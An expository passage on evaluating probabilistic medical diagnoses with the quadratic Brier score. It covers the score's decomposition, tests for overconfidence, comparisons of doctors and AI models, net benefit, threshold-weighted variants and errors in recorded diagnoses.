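The squared base rates add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. In both groups the frequencies differ from the base rates by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the resolution is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. The calibration error is 0.06 in the first group and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.03. The average score is therefore 0.34 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.37. Telling the two groups apart raised the score by 0.06, and overstating appendicitis in one of them lowered it by 0.03.

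Allan Murphy published the three-part split of the Brier score in 1973, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. In that version, the base-rate part is called "uncertainty". On the 0-to-2 scale, it equals 1 minus the sum of the squared base rates. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits Sanders with an earlier two-part version, which leaves resolution and uncertainty combined. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split from yes-or-no questions to questions with several outcomes, for strictly proper rules in general.

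The split is exact, but small groups make both calibration error and resolution look larger than they are. Suppose a flawless assessor gives each of ten patients a 50% chance of having the disease. By chance, three or seven of them will often have it instead of five, and the calibration error for such a group averages 0.05 when it should be 0. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) gives a correction that subtracts the part due to chance, provided that all the patients in a group share the same true probability.

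If no two patients get the same list, each group contains one patient and the calibration error is 1 − Q, which adds no information to Q. Researchers then have to pool similar lists or check one diagnosis at a time. Van der Gaag and Renooij define calibration for one diagnosis at a time. Among patients to whom their model gives a probability of x for some cancer stage, a share x should have that stage. This is easier to check and less demanding than calibration of whole lists.

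### Different faults behind the same average

An assessor who answers fifty-fifty to every yes-or-no question averages 0.5, and so does one who always claims certainty and is right 75% of the time. The table splits both averages for a disease that half the patients have, assuming the second assessor is right equally often about the sick and the healthy. The last row adds an assessor who makes the same choices as the second but gives each one a probability of only 75%.

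| Assessor | Squared base rates | Resolution | Calibration error | Average Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fifty-fifty | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always certain, right 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Always 75% sure, right 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 |

The overconfident assessor is much more useful to a hospital than the one who says fifty-fifty. The hospital can treat every claim of certainty as 75% confidence and get the results in the last row. No such adjustment can improve the fifty-fifty answers, because they contain no information about who is ill.

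*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, resolution is the variance of the assessor's probabilities after each is replaced with the frequency observed when the assessor stated it. Resolution is therefore the skill that remains after this correction. (Q counts both diagnoses, so its resolution is twice that variance.) The correction requires enough past cases to estimate the frequencies, and it works only while the assessor's habits stay the same.

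*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination without isolating either. A poorly calibrated model can also score as well as a calibrated one if its patients' outcomes are easier to predict. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* has an example with two patients whose true risks are 0.3 and 0.7. A model that predicts both risks correctly has an expected b of 0.21, or a Q of 0.58. Another model, tested on patients with true risks of 0.2 and 0.8, predicts 0.445 and 1. It overstates both risks by at least 0.2, but its expected Q is also 0.58.

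### Checking for overconfidence

If the stated probabilities are right, the expected Q for each patient equals the concentration of the list, as the proof of strict properness showed. A calibrated assessor's average Q should therefore be close to their average concentration. An average Q well below that level is a sign of overconfidence, and one well above it is a sign of excessive caution.

Suppose an assessor always assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three diagnoses, though which diagnosis gets 0.8 varies by patient. The concentration is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, which is also the score the assessor would average if these probabilities were accurate. If the first choice is right only 60% of the time, the assessor scores 1.6 − 0.66 = 0.94 on those patients and 0.2 − 0.66 = −0.46 on the rest, so the average falls to 0.6 × 0.94 − 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.38.

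The shortfall of 0.28 isn't the same thing as the calibration error, which is only 0.06 here. If a group's observed frequencies are f_i, its shortfall is

2[p_1(p_1 − f_1) + … + p_n(p_n − f_n)].

The shortfall weights each overstatement by the probability stated and counts understatements with the opposite sign, so it shows whether the assessor overstates or understates on balance. Calibration error squares each overstatement or understatement, so they can't cancel, and it gives the number of points the assessor loses through them.

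A shortfall can also come from bad luck. David Spiegelhalter, a British statistician, published a test for this in 1986 and applied it to medical prognoses and clinical trials. It divides the total gap between scores and expectations by the standard deviation that the gap would have if the stated probabilities were right. The blog post *Predicating Predictivity* (2019) writes it out for any number of outcomes. In terms of Q, with C for the concentration of each patient's list, it is

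Z = [sum of (Q − C)] / √[sum of 4(p_1³ + … + p_n³ − C²)].

The expression under the root follows from Q = 2p_k − C. The assessor fixes C in advance, so the variance of Q is four times that of p_k. If the stated probabilities are right, p_k has mean C and p_k² has mean p_1³ + … + p_n³. With enough independent patients, a calibrated assessor's Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

For the list 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of one score is 0.56. If the assessor is right about 6 of 10 patients, the total shortfall is 2.8 and Z is -1.58, which could easily be luck. If the assessor is right about 12 of 20, Z is -2.24, and luck is an unlikely explanation. So a few dozen patients can be enough to detect gross overconfidence, far fewer than it takes to detect a difference in skill between two good assessors.

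The test can miss poor calibration. An assessor who gives a 50% probability to a disease that 90% of patients have scores exactly 0.5 every time. This equals the concentration, so there is no shortfall to detect, although the calibration error is 0.32. Overconfidence about some patients can also cancel out excessive caution about others.

Lai and colleagues object that the test compares the assessor with an unrealistic standard, perfect prediction, and so is bound to detect a fault in a large sample. If the assessor who states 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is right 78% of the time, Z would be about -5 after 10,000 patients, a clear failure, although the calibration error is only 0.0006. A hospital should therefore look at the size of the shortfall as well as Z. Lai and colleagues also point out that the test assumes independent forecasts, whereas forecasters usually learn from earlier outcomes.

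### What common and rare diseases do to the average

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a program gives every patient a probability of 1%. It scores 0.9998 on each healthy patient and -0.9602 on each sick one, so its average is 0.99 × 0.9998 − 0.01 × 0.9602 = 0.9802. This equals the sum of the squared base rates, 0.99² + 0.01². The program has no resolution, so it is useless for deciding whom to examine, yet its average score is close to the maximum of 1.

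A useful program may score only slightly higher than one that gives every patient the same probability. Suppose a program gives 2% of patients a probability of 40% and everyone else about 0.2%, and both probabilities are correct. Four-fifths of the sick people are in the smaller group, so a clinic could find most of them by examining one patient in fifty. Yet the program's average Q is 0.9864, only 0.006 higher than if it gave everyone the overall rate of 1%. The gain looks larger as a Brier skill score of 0.31, but a modest calibration error could still wipe it out.

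The effect can also make a good doctor look worse than this useless program. A doctor who is 85% sure of every yes-or-no diagnosis, and right 85% of the time, averages 0.745. That may be an excellent result for a disease that half the patients have. *Predicating Predictivity* quotes a similar observation about weather forecasters, who can be right about 90% of the time in Las Vegas by always predicting no rain. On the quadratic scale, a forecaster there would average 0.8 by always claiming certainty that it will stay dry, and 0.82 by always stating a 10% chance of rain.

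Subtracting the sum of squared base rates removes only part of the problem, since two groups of patients with the same base rate can still differ in how predictable they are. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* illustrates the problem with a simulation of two models. One gave each person's true risk of smoking in data based on an American health survey. The other was wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, but it usually got the better score because it was applied to a simulated population in which most risks were low. The article recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population, and the same advice applies to Q.

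### Comparing two assessors on the same patients

Giving both assessors the same patients avoids differences in difficulty. The average difference between their scores on each patient is then evidence of which assessor is closer to the true probabilities. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of patients.

Pairing also removes much of the luck. When the patient turns out to have an unexpected disease, both assessors usually score badly, and the difference between them changes less than either score. For the accurate assessor and the exaggerator at the start of this section, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.27. It takes about 94 patients for the expected lead of 0.055 to reach 1.96 standard errors. If each assessor saw different patients of the same kind, it would take about 900 patients each. (Even then, a study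 of that size would detect the lead only about half the time.)

For yes-or-no questions, the formulas of Lai and colleagues imply that the standard error of the difference in average b is at most the typical difference between the two assessors' probabilities (the root of the average squared difference) divided by the square root of the number of patients. If two doctors typically differ by 0.2 on 100 patients, the standard error is at most 0.02 in b, or 0.04 in Q. A comparison of two programs that nearly always agree has much less noise, but there is also less difference to detect.

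Lai and colleagues applied this to rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had an average b of 0.125, and those made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, give or take 0.010. Forecasts made seven days ahead were worse than those made six days ahead by 0.007, give or take 0.010, so that difference could be luck. Lai and colleagues also credit Redelmeier, Bloch and Hickam with extending Spiegelhalter's test in 1991 to compare two forecasters.

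The rheumatology study compared programs in this way on accuracy. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that the researchers asked to write out its probabilities, chose correctly in 40 of the 52 cases, and GPT-6 Luna in 33. The 95% confidence interval for the paired difference of 13.5 percentage points runs from 3.8 to 25.0. This excludes zero, so the two programs can be told apart even though their separate intervals, 64% to 86% for Sol and 50% to 75% for Luna, overlap a good deal.

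A paired significance test of accuracy uses only the cases that one assessor gets right and the other gets wrong. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 cases in two ways. In one, the model had to ask for each finding. In the other, it saw the whole case and picked out the most useful findings, which a fresh run then used to make the diagnosis. After three steps, accuracy was 33.1% when the model asked and 73.5% when it picked in hindsight. The published odds ratio of 15.6 implies that only the hindsight version was right in 78 cases and only the other version in 5. The significance test did not use the remaining 98 cases. A paired comparison of Q uses more of the data, because two assessors with the same first choice can still get different scores.

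Running a program several times on the same patients doesn't increase the number of patients. Madrid-García and colleagues ran every program three times, using the first run for the main analysis and the others to check how stable the answers were. Treating the runs as 156 separate cases would have made the intervals much too narrow. They also adjusted their significance tests because they compared five programs with Sol, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance.

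### Acute abdominal pain in Copenhagen

Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard worked through most of these distinctions for diagnosis in 1978. Their example throughout was the Copenhagen Acute Abdominal Pain Study, which was about diagnosis by computer. Bjerregaard, Hilden and others had tried a system from Leeds on Copenhagen patients and reported on it in 1976.

The first part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* presents tables before it introduces any scoring rule. One table separates confident diagnoses from uncertain ones. Another, the exclusion matrix, shows which diseases the program judged improbable. Such a table is useful alongside Q, because Q can penalize an assessor only lightly for ruling out the patient's actual disease.

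The second part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, on calibration, presents statistical tests for overconfident diagnoses and for what the three researchers called size bias, a program's tendency to diagnose common diseases too often. Suppose half of all patients have appendicitis and a quarter have each of two other diseases, but a program gives everyone probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its average score is 0.36, while giving everyone the true base rates would average 0.375. That difference is easy to miss in a table of scores. Comparing the average stated probability of each disease with its frequency would reveal the bias, because the program gives appendicitis a 60% probability when only 50% of patients have it.

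The third part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* distinguishes discriminatory ability, sharpness and reliability. Sharpness usually means how concentrated the stated probabilities are, whether or not they are right, so an assessor who always claims certainty is maximally sharp. The paper has separate sections on uncommon diseases and on dividing the patients into subgroups, the two cases where an overall average is most likely to mislead.

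### The cancer network, stage by stage

Van der Gaag and Renooij's study of oesophageal cancer gives enough detail to break an average score into its parts. Two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute helped build the model, which has 42 variables and almost 1,000 probabilities. It was tested on 156 patients whose data had not been used to build it. Each patient's record contained between 6 and 21 symptoms and test results, and the correct answer was the stage the attending doctor had recorded.

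The table breaks down the model's average Q of 0.71 by the stage it chose. The averages are the published ones, converted from Brier's scale. The last column shows what the score would be if the model's list were replaced with the frequencies of the true stages among the patients in that row.

| Model's first choice | Patients | Correct | Average Q | Score for the observed frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
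| I | 3 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| IIA | 48 | 37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| III | 47 | 36 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| IVA | 35 | 35 | 0.92 | 1 |
| IVB | 23 | 23 | 0.94 | 1 |
| All patients | 156 | 133 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The model predicted stage IVA or IVB for 58 patients and was right every time. It lost points on these patients only because it gave the correct stage a probability below 1. All its errors were among patients it placed in earlier stages. Of the 11 patients it wrongly placed in stage IIA, ten had stage III. It never predicted stage IIB, although four patients had it.

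The squared base rates add up to 0.24, so resolution minus calibration error is 0.47. Most of the resolution comes from the model's first choices. Someone who knew only the model's first choice for each patient, and how often each choice was right, would average 0.76. Part of the advantage over the model's 0.71 is hindsight, since these frequencies come from the same 156 patients. The rest would come from correcting the model's caution.

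Neither of the two papers on the model gives a margin of error, but the differences between the published averages imply a margin of at least 0.05 in either direction. That is small compared with the model's lead over the base rates. *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters* (Van der Gaag and Renooij, 2003) adds another baseline, the stage probabilities that the model gives before any findings are entered. This baseline scores 0.20, below the 0.24 for the recorded frequencies, which had the advantage of coming from the same patients used in the scoring.

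They also suggest using the worst scores to look for errors in the model. One patient with stage IIA, whom the model placed in stage III, scored -0.52, which is possible only if the model was fairly sure of a wrong stage. The ten stage III patients whom it placed in IIA averaged 0.11, so it was less sure about them. The patient who scored -0.52 would be a good first case to check for a wrong probability in the model or a wrong entry in the medical record.

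### Language models with a list of candidate diagnoses

Several 2026 studies that collected probabilities from AI models in medical tasks confirm that calibration on one kind of case is a poor guide to calibration on another. Madrid-García and colleagues gave the program Jev 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialist examinations. Its average probability on its own choice was within two percentage points of its accuracy, in both Spanish and English. On the 52 case descriptions with longer lists of options, its average probability exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points.

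They gave no margin of error for that gap, but we can calculate one using Spiegelhalter's reasoning. If Jev's probabilities had been right, its number of correct choices would have had a standard deviation of at most 3.4. Jev made 26 correct choices, while its probabilities implied about 34. The difference is at least 2.4 standard deviations, so Jev's overconfidence on these cases was probably real.

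Larger samples make such differences clearer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models that return a probability for each option, on up to 1,273 questions. Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90 on 877 questions, with an average of 0.982, and 98.3% of those answers were right. Solar Decide did so on 1,017 questions, with an average of 0.979, but only 89.2% of those answers were right. A single answer would not show this difference, because both models would typically give it a probability of about 98%.

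The binary Brier score for the chosen answers ranged from 0.071 to 0.178 across the models, but that can't be converted to Q.

A study by You and colleagues scored full lists of probabilities, though for triage actions rather than diagnoses. Jev's average Q was 0.39, well above the 0.27 for stating how often each action occurred in a separate development set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.21, below the 0.25 for an even spread, although it chose actions better than the baselines that ignored the patient. The 95% interval for Jev's improvement in squared error over the even spread was 5% to 31%. Gemini's interval ran from 21% worse to 9% better, so the study doesn't establish that its probabilities were worse than an even spread.

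In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to a doctor's. They made 1,050 cases from published case reports, each with the true diagnosis and nine plausible alternatives. The model received the findings one at a time, about 26 per case, and after each one could wait or submit a diagnosis. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to write each of the ten names and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. Among cases where the model had not yet submitted a diagnosis when the evidence first singled one out, nine models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

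The models did much worse if they could choose when to answer, especially with a "thinking" mode that lets them reason at length first. In all seven models tested with it, thinking raised the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model gives its top choice and how often that choice is right. With thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had a calibration error of 74%, up from 31%. It also submitted too early in 94% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%.

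A calibrated model could have answered early and still scored reasonably under Q by spreading its probability over the diagnoses that remained possible. These models concentrated it on too few. Part of the effect may come from the method, because a model that has reasoned its way to a diagnosis is very likely to write that name next, whatever doubts came up along the way. Feng and colleagues didn't report quadratic scores. A low calibration error wouldn't have guaranteed good ones, since a model that states the same base rates for every patient can have a calibration error near zero.

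*DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked medical-imaging models to list four diagnoses with probabilities adding up to 1. Several models put substantial probability on clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when they had also listed a plausible one. The paper's "Brier-style" measure compares the highest probability with a graded mark for the diagnosis, so it isn't a quadratic score.

Comparisons with doctors have mostly used other measures. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That figure counts correct diagnoses and doesn't measure how well the tool or the physicians judged their own uncertainty. In the mouth-lesion study, specialists and Gemini stated probabilities for the same patients, but the squared errors cover only their first choices.

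*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well ChatGPT and two intensive care specialists predicted whether patients with a burst brain aneurysm would later suffer a shortage of blood in the brain. In the main analysis, ChatGPT's discrimination was no worse than the specialists', within a margin set in advance, in all three phases of care. But the specialists had chosen among four risk categories, while ChatGPT gave finer probabilities. When the researchers reduced ChatGPT's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show that it was no worse within that margin in the first phase.

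Coarse categories considerably affect a measure of discrimination that ranks patients, because everyone in the same category is tied. They would affect Q less. If four equal categories cover the range from 0 to 1, and the grader treats each as its midpoint, a doctor's probability changes by at most 0.125. The largest expected loss for a calibrated doctor is 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.03 per patient, and the average is about 0.01 if the probabilities are evenly spread.

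## What the score leaves out

Suppose a patient with a kidney stone sees two doctors, and both give the stone a probability of 0.6. The first puts the other 0.4 on constipation, while the second puts it on a ruptured aortic aneurysm, which often kills within hours. Each doctor scores 0.68, although only the second doctor's list would lead to an emergency scan.

The doctors' errors can also get the same score when one is much more harmful than the other. If the patient has the aneurysm, the first doctor, who gave it no chance, scores -0.52. If the patient has constipation, the second doctor also scores -0.52. The first mistake may kill the patient, while the second may only lead to an unnecessary scan. Q scores them equally because it treats all diagnoses alike, which was the first of Selten's requirements.

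A grader could multiply each disease's squared error by a weight before adding them up. The weighted score would still be strictly proper, because each squared error has its lowest expected value when the doctor states the probability they believe. With a weight of 5 on the aneurysm and 1 on the other two diseases, the first doctor's penalty for overlooking the aneurysm is 5.52, and the second doctor's penalty for overlooking constipation is 2.16. But the weight also applies to false alarms. If the patient has a kidney stone, the weight raises the second doctor's penalty from 0.32 to 0.96 because that doctor suspected an aneurysm. A clinic that wants to encourage such suspicion needs a measure that separates missed cases from false alarms.

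### Net benefit

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued that nobody should use the binary Brier score, b, to decide which test or model doctors should adopt. They recommend net benefit, which starts from a treatment threshold t, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient should get treatment. A threshold of 5% means that leaving a sick patient untreated is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one. Then

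net benefit = (share of patients who are sick and treated) − t/(1 − t) × (share of patients who are healthy and treated).

Both shares are of all patients. Treating nobody gives 0, and treating exactly the sick gives the prevalence of the disease.

Their main example is a disease that 20% of patients have. It is fatal if missed, but a fairly harmless treatment cures it. They suggest this could be cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which a surgeon can remove. The sensitive test in the table detects the disease in 95% of patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 50% of those who don't. For the specific test, these figures are 50% and 95%.

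| Test, policy or model | b (lower is better) | Net benefit, 5% threshold | Net benefit, 20% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.041 |

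Assel and colleagues use these figures to compare the two tests, the two blanket policies, the tests with a model, and the two miscalibrated models. When the disease is dangerous and the treatment is mild, the 5% column is the relevant one. In that column, the sensitive test is best, treating everyone beats treating no one, and overstating the risk is better than understating it. Ranking by b reverses all three of these orderings.

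In a 2017 study of Zika virus, a rule that detected 81% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 58% of uninfected patients had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 97% of uninfected patients.

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from treating a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. If each result is replaced by the share of patients with that result who are sick, b becomes 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one. The specific test still has the lower b, but the gap nearly closes. The net benefit of the specific test also changes if doctors know these shares. About 12% of patients with a negative result are sick, so a doctor with a 5% threshold would treat them anyway. The specific test would then have the same net benefit as treating everyone, 0.158, which makes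 it useless at that threshold but not harmful.

Assel and colleagues say they still use the Brier score in the early stages of building a model. They also admit that net benefit needs a threshold from outside the data, and that it assumes the benefits and harms of treatment are much the same for every patient, apart from patients' own preferences.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

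The reply to this criticism uses Schervish's theorem, which shows that b does measure the losses from treatment decisions, averaged over every possible threshold t. The penalties are again 1 − t for a missed case and t for an unnecessary treatment.

Take 1,000 patients, 200 of them sick, and a threshold of 5%. The sensitive test misses 10 sick patients and leads to treatment for 400 healthy ones, so the loss is 10 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.05 = 29.5, or 0.0295 per patient. The specific test misses 100 and leads to treatment for 40 healthy patients, for a loss of 97, or 0.097 per patient. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove that this loss and net benefit always pick the same model at any one threshold. In terms of the loss per patient,

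net benefit = prevalence − loss/(1 − t),

which for the sensitive test is 0.2 − 0.0295/0.95 = 0.169, as in the table.

Now let the threshold vary from 0 to 1. A sick patient with a stated probability p goes untreated at every threshold above p, and adding up the penalty 1 − t over those thresholds gives (1 − p)²/2. A healthy patient gets treated at every threshold below p, and adding up t gives p²/2. In both cases the total is half the squared error, so

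average loss over all thresholds = b/2.

*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) includes the factor of one half in the result. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits it from the main statement, although the proof contains it. Omitting it doesn't change how models rank.

| Threshold | Loss per patient, sensitive test | Loss per patient, specific test |
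| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.097 |
| 20% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.070 |
| 80% | 0.322 | 0.052 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.205 | 0.070 |

The specific test has the better b because it does better at every threshold above 20%. A threshold of 80% would mean that an unnecessary treatment is four times as bad as a missed case, which is absurd for a deadly disease with a mild cure. So Assel and colleagues are right about their example, but the problem is the range of thresholds, not squared error itself.

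### Restricting or weighting the thresholds

Flores and colleagues therefore average the loss over only the thresholds that doctors might plausibly use. If these range from 5% to 20%, the grader moves any stated probability outside the range to the nearer end and takes the squared error. The grader then subtracts the squared error that a perfect answer of 0 or 1 would have after the same move. Averaging these differences over patients and dividing by the width of the range gives twice the average loss within it.

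A sick patient whom the test called healthy then adds 0.95² − 0.8² = 0.2625 before the division, and a healthy patient whom it called sick adds 0.2² − 0.05² = 0.0375, so the first error counts seven times as much as the second. Lower scores are better, so the order reverses, with the sensitive test at 0.12 and the specific test at 0.18. Treating everyone scores 0.20 and treating no one 0.35, so those two are also in the sensible order.

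Flores and colleagues also applied the method to breast cancer. The drug tamoxifen lowers the risk of the disease but has side effects, and American authorities have recommended it above risk thresholds ranging from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%, had a higher b over all thresholds (0.0415) than each of three other models (0.0263), but it had the lowest loss of the four between 1.66% and 3%.

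The restricted score is proper but no longer strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, an assessor who believes 1% gets the same score for stating 0%, 1% or 4%, and one who believes 60% can state 99% without lowering their score. That may not matter for the treatment decision, but it matters if a patient wants to know the actual risk.

Zhu and colleagues keep every threshold but give some more weight, which preserves strict propriety as long as no range of thresholds has zero weight. They describe the weights with bell-like curves from the beta family. Two of their examples, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15), peak at a threshold of 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but the second is narrower. Under the first curve, the two tests above tie, with an average loss of 0.088 each. Under the second, the sensitive test does better, with an average loss of 0.075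 compared with 0.090 for the other test. Two doctors who agree on the most typical threshold could therefore disagree about which test is better if they chose curves of different widths. Flores and colleagues object to such curves because clinicians can more easily name the ends of a range than the spread of a distribution.

The weights should be the same for every test being compared. Hand showed in *Evaluating diagnostic tests* that the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of discrimination, breaks this rule. It can be read as an average loss whose weights depend on the test, as if missing a disease did more harm with one test than with another.

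Averaging also assumes that losses at different thresholds are on the same scale. For b, this means that the harm of a missed case plus the harm of an unnecessary treatment must be the same at every threshold. Millard and colleagues test this on heart disease prevention, where a doctor might offer lifestyle advice alone at a lower risk and advice plus statins at a higher one. A treatment's price and side effects reduce the harm of missing a case and increase the harm of treating unnecessarily by the same amount, so they cancel in the total, which leaves only the treatment's effectiveness. The totals at the two thresholds therefore match only if adding statins does no extra good. Net benefit assumes instead that a missed case is equally bad at every threshold, which often fails too. These assumptions don't matter if one model is best at every relevant threshold, but otherwise someone has to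 estimate the actual harms.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly) recommends reporting net benefit and a measure of calibration alongside b. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends net benefit to models that inform a continuum of decisions rather than a single one.

### Scoring by the patient's loss

Doctors can seldom use a single threshold to act on a list of several diagnoses, because different diseases call for different treatments. Flores and colleagues leave such questions to future work, but the Copenhagen group had already proposed an answer. In the fourth part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Habbema and Hilden (1981) argued that a diagnostic program should be scored as if it treated the patients itself. For each patient, the grader finds the treatment with the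 lowest expected loss according to the program's probabilities. The program's score is the average loss that patients would suffer from those treatments.

For the two doctors at the start of this section, suppose the patient loss is 100 for a missed aneurysm, 1 for an unnecessary scan, and 0 for everything else. A scan is then worthwhile if the probability of an aneurysm is above 1/101, or about 1%. Only the second doctor's list leads to a scan. If one patient in 50 with these symptoms has an aneurysm, the average patient loss is 2 for the first list and 0.98 for the second, even though Q scored the lists equally.

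This score is proper, because an honest list leads to the treatment that the assessor expects to do least harm. But it isn't strictly proper, because any probability above 1% for the aneurysm leads to the same scan, so a doctor who says 2% gets the same score as one who says 90%. The score is also calculated as if the program's list determined the treatment, while in practice a doctor may overrule it.

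Habbema and Hilden said the chief difficulty of their approach was finding good medical values for the table of losses, and they extended the approach to cases where the losses vary from patient to patient. In the example, if the loss for a missed aneurysm were 40 units instead of 100, the first list would have a loss of 0.8 per patient and become the better one. Q needs no such table, which is a large part of its appeal for comparing programs that different hospitals will use for different purposes.

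### When the final diagnosis may be wrong

Every score so far depends on knowing what the patient had. If 5% of the final diagnoses for a yes-or-no question are wrong at random, an assessor who is always certain and always right averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 instead of 1.

The errors also change which statement scores best. Suppose 5% of records are wrong and an assessor correctly believes that a disease has a probability of 0.99. The record will confirm the disease with a probability of 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941, so the assessor gets the best expected score by stating 0.941. The distortion is worse for rare diseases. If 1% of patients have the disease, about 5.9% of records will show it, and most of those will be wrong. A program that gives every patient the true rate of 1% scores 0.884 on average, while one that gives every patient 6% scores 0.889.

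Mistakes that aren't random can do more damage. In the oesophageal cancer study, a program that made the same mistakes as the attending doctors would have gained points for them, because the study treated the doctors' records as correct.

At BNAIC 2004, a Belgian-Dutch conference on artificial intelligence, Renooij proposed a modified Brier score for such cases. Let m_i be the probability that the patient really has diagnosis i, given what the record says. The new score replaces the 1 and 0s of the recorded answer with these probabilities, so it is

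(p_1 − m_1)² + … + (p_n − m_n)²,

multiplied by a number that makes the worst possible statement score 2. If all records are reliable, this is the original Brier score.

In Renooij's example with two diagnoses, a record of the first is correct 80% of the time. The scores below apply when the record shows the first diagnosis.

| Stated probability of the first diagnosis | Original Brier score | Modified score |
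| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

The modified score penalises an assessor for being surer than the record justifies, even if the assessor has evidence that the record doesn't reflect. In the same example, a record of the second diagnosis leaves a 10% chance that the patient has the first. The assessor's best stated probability for the first diagnosis is therefore always between 0.1 and 0.8, even when the patient's diagnosis is beyond doubt. Renooij acknowledges that the score isn't proper, but replies that assessors may not know how they are being scored and can't predict what the record will say. That is a fair defence when the score is used to grade a finished program, but it fails if a developer trains a program on the score.

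A different correction keeps the rule strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question with a known error rate e, let Q_1 be the quadratic score if the record is right and Q_2 the score if it is wrong. The corrected score is

[(1 − e)Q_1 − eQ_2]/(1 − 2e).

The corrected score, averaged over the random errors in the records, equals the score the assessor would have got with the true diagnosis. With an error rate of 10%, an assessor who is certain scores 1.25 when the record agrees and -1.25 when it doesn't. If the assessor is always right, these average 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1. The corrected score is noisier, so a study needs more patients, and the correction works only if the errors are independent of the assessor's statements. Both methods also require the error rates, which usually means having experts re-examine a sample of cases.

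### Two diseases at once

Q requires exactly one correct diagnosis. Suppose a patient has both appendicitis and a kidney stone, and the grader records only appendicitis. An assessor who gave each a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one who was certain of appendicitis and missed the stone scores 1. If the grader had recorded only the stone, the second assessor would have scored -1.

One remedy is to list every combination of diseases as a separate diagnosis. Q then works as before, but four diseases make 16 combinations and ten make 1,024, far too many for a doctor to assign probabilities to.

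The other remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each disease and add up the scores. The assessor can then give both appendicitis and the stone a high probability. This method is practical, and the score for each question is still strictly proper. However, it doesn't test whether the assessor knows which diseases tend to occur together. It can also rank assessors differently than scoring a single list of combinations would, as McCutcheon's example of two conditions showed.

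### A diagnosis missing from the list

If the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, there is no p_k to put in the formula. The grader can set p_k to zero, which makes the score minus the concentration. That is -1 if the assessor was certain of one diagnosis and -0.25 if they spread their probability evenly over four. If the grader instead drops the case, as in the main analysis of the rheumatology study, the assessor gets no score for it.

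When the true diagnosis isn't on the list, a grader can drop the case or score it with an outcome of 0 for every listed diagnosis. The two policies reward different answers. Suppose an assessor gives three listed diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance of something else. If the grader drops unlisted cases, the assessor gets the best expected score by reporting 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the grader scores them with zeros, the best report is about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17. Dropping the cases also hides the mistakes of a program that confidently picks from the list when the answer isn't there.

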